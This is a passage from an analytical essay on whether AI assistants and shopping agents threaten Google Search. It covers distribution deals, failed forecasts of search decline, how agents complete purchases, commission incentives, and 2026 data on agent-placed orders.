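Comet and Atlas run on Chromium, the open-source code that Google develops for Chrome. This saves their developers years of work and lets the browsers display nearly every website correctly. They rely on Google for the code, but Google can't use it to set their defaults. Getting people to install the browsers is harder. OpenAI can advertise Atlas to ChatGPT users, but most of them already have Chrome. Google has not neglected Chrome as Microsoft did Internet Explorer, and has built Gemini into it.

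Rival assistants can also reach phone users through deals with manufacturers. Weeks before the 2025 hearing, Google wrote to three of its Android partners to waive contract terms that might have stopped them from promoting rival assistants. Motorola agreed to preload Perplexity, though not on the home screen and without a spoken phrase to open it. In February 2026 Samsung announced that owners of its new Galaxy phones would be able to open Perplexity by voice. These deals suggest that ending exclusivity gives small rivals some help. But Google has its own agreements with Samsung, Motorola and Lenovo to promote Gemini, and it is still allowed to pay for them.

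Gemini also creates a conflict inside Google. According to testimony at the hearing, the company wanted Gemini to send shoppers to Google Search, where it could show them ads. Sissie Hsiao, who had run Gemini, said the product had failed if people had to search after using it. Gemini and Search both depend on getting the user's first question, and each would handle it differently. Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson found similar conflicts at IBM and Microsoft.

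Apple has made deals with both OpenAI and Google. In December 2024 it added ChatGPT to its devices as an outside service that Siri could call on, and Cue testified that Apple had compared several assistants before choosing OpenAI. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced a multiyear agreement under which Google's Gemini models would become the basis for Apple's own, including those behind a more personal version of Siri planned for that year. Bloomberg had reported that Apple would pay Google about $1 billion a year. Google was paying Apple about twenty times as much to be the default search engine in Safari.

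The Siri agreement gives Google a place on the iPhone that OpenAI wanted, but a less visible one than Google has in Safari. Apple decides what Siri's answers look like, whether they contain links and whether anyone can advertise beside them. Google's role resembles Microsoft's when it supplied the operating system for IBM's PC, except that nobody writes programs for the model behind Siri, so Apple could change suppliers without most iPhone owners noticing.

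## Past forecasts, and the arguments still in dispute

On December 1, 2022, the day after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Gmail's creator Paul Buchheit wrote on Twitter that Google might be only "a year or two away from total disruption," Fortune (2023) reported. Few people who have since predicted the end of Google Search have given a date. The research firm Gartner did in February 2024, when it forecast that traditional search volume would fall 25% by 2026. Gartner (2025) made a similar forecast about mobile apps.

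In May 2025, Apple's Eddy Cue testified that searches in Safari had fallen. He also predicted that AI companies would eventually replace standard search engines, according to Search Engine Land, but he set no deadline. Google replied that its total queries were still growing.

### How the forecasts turned out

| Forecast or claim | Measure | Deadline | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
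| Buchheit: AI will eliminate Google's results page | Google's income from the page | December 2024 | Wrong. Search revenue rose from $162 billion in 2022 to $198 billion in 2024 |
| Gartner: searches will fall 25% | Volume of "traditional" search | 2026 | Wrong for Google's total queries, which are growing |
| Cue: AI companies will replace search engines | None | None | Undecided |
| Google: queries are still growing | Total queries | None, since it described the present | Google has since reported faster growth, but no totals |
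| Gartner: mobile app use will fall 25% | App use | 2027 | Undecided |

Buchheit was wrong about the outcome but predicted much of the mechanism. He expected an AI in the browser's search bar to gather material with the old search engine and summarize it, which is close to how AI Mode works. He also argued that Google could not fully deploy AI without destroying the most valuable part of its business. AI Mode earns less per query, but Google put its AI summaries mostly on informational searches, where it had little advertising to lose.

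Vaguer predictions have held up better because they are harder to disprove. A week after Buchheit's post, Mollman (2022), in *ChatGPT gained 1 million users in under a week*, called the chatbot "primed to disrupt search as we know it" but did not say how that disruption would be measured. About a month later, in *Do Large Language Models Threaten Google?*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng answered that they might but faced hurdles.

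Gartner's forecast of a 25% drop in searches was never close to coming true. The largest cut that the household studies found among regular ChatGPT users was 39%. For total searches to fall 25%, people responsible for nearly two-thirds of them would have had to cut back that much (0.25 ÷ 0.39 = 0.64).

Gartner's forecast can be defended only if "traditional" searches are those without an AI Overview. AI Overviews now appear on about 43% of U.S. searches, up from almost none in early 2024. If the total number of searches had grown 30% over that time, the number without an overview would have fallen by about a quarter, to 74% of its old level (1.3 × 0.57). But Gartner expected people to leave search engines for chatbots, and these people were still using Google. Gartner's own view has since changed. After surveying 377 U.S. consumers, Gartner (2026) reported that only about a third thought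 chatbots were as effective as search engines for learning something new, and concluded that AI tools were "far from replacing traditional channels."

Cue's statement about Safari is hard to check because neither Apple nor Google published the numbers. heise online's *Fewer searches with Google in Safari* notes that Google gave no details to support its reply. Evans (2025) pointed out that Apple's payments from Google gave Cue a reason to tell the judge that the market was already competitive. Investors still took Cue seriously, and Alphabet's shares fell 7.5% on the day of his statement to $152.80, according to MLex. Even after their plunge in October 2026, the shares were more than 80% above that price. In January 2026, Apple chose Google as the supplier for its own AI models.

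### How an agent books or buys

The early forecasts were about answering questions. The argument is now moving to agents, AI programs that carry out a task for the user, such as buying a television. Suppose the traveler from the earlier examples asks an agent for two train tickets from Paris to Milan on Friday morning, with room for a folding bicycle, for less than $200. The purchase then takes six steps:

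1. Search. The model turns her request into several searches. Google's Robby Stein calls this "query fanout" in eWeek's *Google’s Future Search AI Gets Personal*, and Google's version also uses map listings and current information from businesses.
2. Compare. The agent reads the pages it can open and picks a train.
3. Fill the basket. The agent either clicks and types its way through the railway's website, as a person would, or exchanges structured messages with the railway's computers.
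4. Approve. The traveler sees the tickets, the total and the card, and confirms with a fingerprint or a scan of her face.
5. Pay. The card network issues a token, a substitute card number, so neither the agent nor the railway sees the real one.
6. Fulfil. The railway issues the tickets and handles any refund.

The approval and payment steps follow ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on November 13, 2026, for U.S. subscribers to its Pro plan. OpenAI built the wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*).

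Structured messages need a shared standard. If ten assistants each had to connect to 1,000 shops separately, they would need 10,000 connections. If they all supported one standard, they would need 1,010, one for each assistant and shop. OpenAI and Google each promote a standard. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining UCP*, counted only 26 sites that had adopted Google's Universal Commerce Protocol by September. An agent that uses a shop's ordinary pages doesn't need the shop's cooperation, but the shop can try to block it.

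### Who chooses the supplier

On a search results page, a traveler chooses among links and labeled ads. If she instructs an agent and names a railway, she still makes the choice, but if she gives only a time and a price limit, the agent makes it. She can reject the basket it shows her, but she won't see the alternatives unless she asks. OpenAI expects people eventually to hand over purchases entirely and set only limits on spending, categories or dates. Only the agent would then compare sellers.

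Many web pages load their contents in ways that agents miss, which leaves agents with less to compare. In *AX is the New AEO*, Finder, Elovic and colleagues (2026) paired 528 businesses whose sites agents could read easily with 528 that were about as well known but whose sites were harder to read. They had four agents answer customers' questions about each business. Across 37,927 runs, the agents clearly recommended the businesses with readable sites 1.9 times as often as the others. When agents couldn't read a company's own site, they relied more on other people's pages about it.

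The researchers work for ora, which produces the readability scores, and the pairs may have differed in unmeasured ways. Every question named the business, so the study shows how warmly an agent describes a company the customer already has in mind, not which of several rivals it would pick. The rate of clear recommendations varied sevenfold among the four agents. Some of that variation may be a difference in tone, but it suggests that a company's prospects could depend on which agent its customers use.

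Sellers can also exclude themselves by blocking AI agents. United Airlines announced in November that it would block agents from booking tickets. Amazon blocked Muse, the agent that Meta introduced in September, citing security, privacy and transparency, according to *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026).

The law has given Amazon limited help so far. In August a federal appeals court lifted an injunction that had kept Perplexity's shopping agent off Amazon's site. The judges wrote that the ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). They reasoned that when an agent visits the site on a user's instructions, the visitor is the user, not Perplexity (Rijo, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping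 agent*, 2026). Amazon has since amended its complaint and accuses Perplexity of misleading the court. The ruling didn't stop Amazon from blocking Muse by technical means a few weeks later.

### Who could charge for the choice

The company that runs the agent could charge the seller a commission, sell a better position on the agent's shortlist, or charge the user a subscription. OpenAI charges no commission on Wallet purchases for now.

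In the earlier advertising example, Google earned $23 from 100 searches for trains. Suppose three of those searches each led to the purchase of a $100 ticket. An agent that completed the three purchases without showing any ads would need a commission of nearly 8% to earn as much. If it completed six, it would need less than 4%.

A commission also gives the agent's owner a reason to steer users toward companies that pay it. If one railway charges $80 and pays no commission, while another charges $88 and pays 10%, the owner earns $8.80 by recommending the more expensive one. Search ads create a similar incentive, but the cheaper railway usually appears on the same page. Charging for a subscription instead of taking commissions avoids the problem, but most people who use assistants don't pay for them.

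The seller could instead end up charging the agent's owner. As with the browser and the operating system, the money is likely to go to whichever layer is harder to replace. If thousands of shops sell the same phone charger and most buyers use one agent, that agent's owner can demand a fee from the shops. If ten agents can all complete a purchase but only one airline flies the route, the airline can refuse to pay any of them.

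Google may also gain from what it knows about unfinished purchases. In October 2026 it launched Universal Cart in the United States, a shopping cart inside Search and the Gemini app. *Google's Universal Cart Is Live* (Southern, 2026) reports that shoppers either pay in the cart or go on to the store's site. *Google Search product panels gain Add to cart and Buy now buttons* (Rijo, 2026) reports that shops cannot see the carts people save there. Shops therefore cannot tell which shoppers to remind about an abandoned cart, and Google could sell advertisers the chance to reach those people.

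### How much people use agents

Most people still do their own buying. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) reports that AI agents placed about one order in 6,150 that day. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for some part of their shopping, but only 23% trust it to handle the transaction.

Their caution seems reasonable. Visa had 22 agents make 15 shopping trips each for a television, a laptop or a hair appliance, and the agents bought or suggested something suitable on only 57% of the trips. Many misinterpreted what the shopper wanted or didn't ask the right questions.

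Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) reports that AI agents placed 197 times as many orders in late November as in the previous year's peak season. Another year of such growth would raise agents' share from one order in 6,150 to about one in 30. Forter sells fraud prevention to online shops, so it benefits if they worry about agents, but its data also show which agents people use.

| Agent | Share of agent orders, November 23–29 | How it checks out |
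|---|---|---|
| Muse (Meta) | 53% | The shop's own pages |
| Grok (xAI) | 19% | The shop's own pages |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 18% | OpenAI's protocol |
| Instinct | 6% | The shop's own pages |
| ChatGPT Agent (OpenAI) | 2% | The shop's own pages |
| Google | 2% | Google's protocol |

Agent orders rose sixteenfold between early September and late November. Muse, which did not exist at the start of that period, accounts for about half of the rise. Orders through the other agents still grew roughly sevenfold.

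Google has been adding ways to buy and book. In mid-November it made Gemini's task mode, formerly a $19.99 feature, free in six countries, and gave U.S. users card payments and AI phone calls to businesses (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*). By December 1 people in Australia and India could also buy products inside AI Mode (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Expands AI Mode Purchases To US, Australia, and India*).

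In late November, Business Insider published details of an internal document in which Liz Reid, Google's head of search, describes Search in 2027 and beyond as a "personal knowledge agent." It would know people's interests and subscriptions, use their apps and data, and eventually act for them (McNeal, 2026, *Google wants to transform Search into a proactive 'personal knowledge agent'*).

In one scenario, Search would use a traveler's schedule, budget, diet and existing bookings to arrange transport, hotels and meals for a business trip to Japan. It would make reservations with her approval. EconoTimes' *Internal Google Roadmap Envisions Search That Learns, Advises and Acts* (2026) notes that the roadmap gives no launch date.

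### Where people will start

OpenAI is betting that people will start a task wherever they can finish it. Chaya Nayak, who leads its payment products, said that when people find something they want to buy, "we want to be able to get them through to that endpoint," according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). If the assistant already knows a traveler's budget and the other details of her trip, sending her to another site means she has to explain them again. Once she can plan and pay in one conversation, she has little reason to open a search engine first.

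OpenAI's own record is a reason to doubt that an assistant will become the gateway. It launched Instant Checkout in the fall of 2025, soon backed away from it, and by March had turned to helping people find and compare products. A browser threatened Windows only if it could run enough applications, and similarly, people whose assistant cannot buy from Amazon or book a United flight still need to go elsewhere. But an assistant could become the gateway without completing any sales if people went to it first for advice.

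Reid believes Google will remain the gateway by changing Search itself. In *Google Exec Says Data Gives It an Edge in AI Search*, Woo reports her argument that the company's data and its experience building search products give it an advantage. An agent needs to know a person's plans, and Google already runs many people's email, calendar and maps. It can also put the agent behind a search box that they use every day.

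However, an agent that picks one hotel doesn't need to show a page of competing hotel ads, so Google has more to lose from a good agent than OpenAI or Meta does. Google also has two products that could become the agent, Search and Gemini, and testimony in the search case showed that their goals already conflict. People would also have to give Google much more access to their lives. In an email that McNeal quotes, Reid acknowledged "shifting user sentiment" and "fatigue with low-quality content." Google's 2% share of agent orders is weaker evidence against her, because most of its purchasing features are only a few months old.

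Gartner now holds that assistants and search complement each other. The best evidence for this is the many requests to assistants that nobody would have typed into a search engine, such as the traveler's message to her sister. Google's queries have also kept growing alongside ChatGPT, though both totals can grow even while regular users search less. Assistants also complemented search partly because they couldn't finish some tasks. When ChatGPT could recommend a television but not buy it, people had to go elsewhere to make the purchase. If agents start making those purchases, Google will lose the searches that earn it the most, and its profit could fall even as it handles more queries than ever.

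Some retailers are preparing for a market with no single gateway. Tony Spring, the chief executive of Macy's, told a Fortune conference that his company's only question was "Which are going to be the best tools to partner with." Target sells through ChatGPT, Walmart has a partnership with Google, and Amazon has its own assistant, which the consulting firm Kearney credits with $12 billion in extra sales last year. Forter's figures also suggest a divided market, because Meta's agent places the most orders but another company makes the most popular assistant. When software does the comparing, checking three places takes the user no more effort than checking one, so her starting point matters less.

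What AI agents learn about their users could concentrate the market again. A search engine is easy to leave because it needs to know little about its users. An agent that has learned someone's diet, budget and favorite airline is harder to replace, since the next one would have to be taught all of it again. Reid's document presents the same idea as a selling point: "Search will get better the more you use it." Personalization would give Google, or whichever company got there first, the switching costs that search has never had. Europe's Digital Markets Act lets Google's users take their data to another service, but it isn't clear that this covers what an agent has inferred about them.
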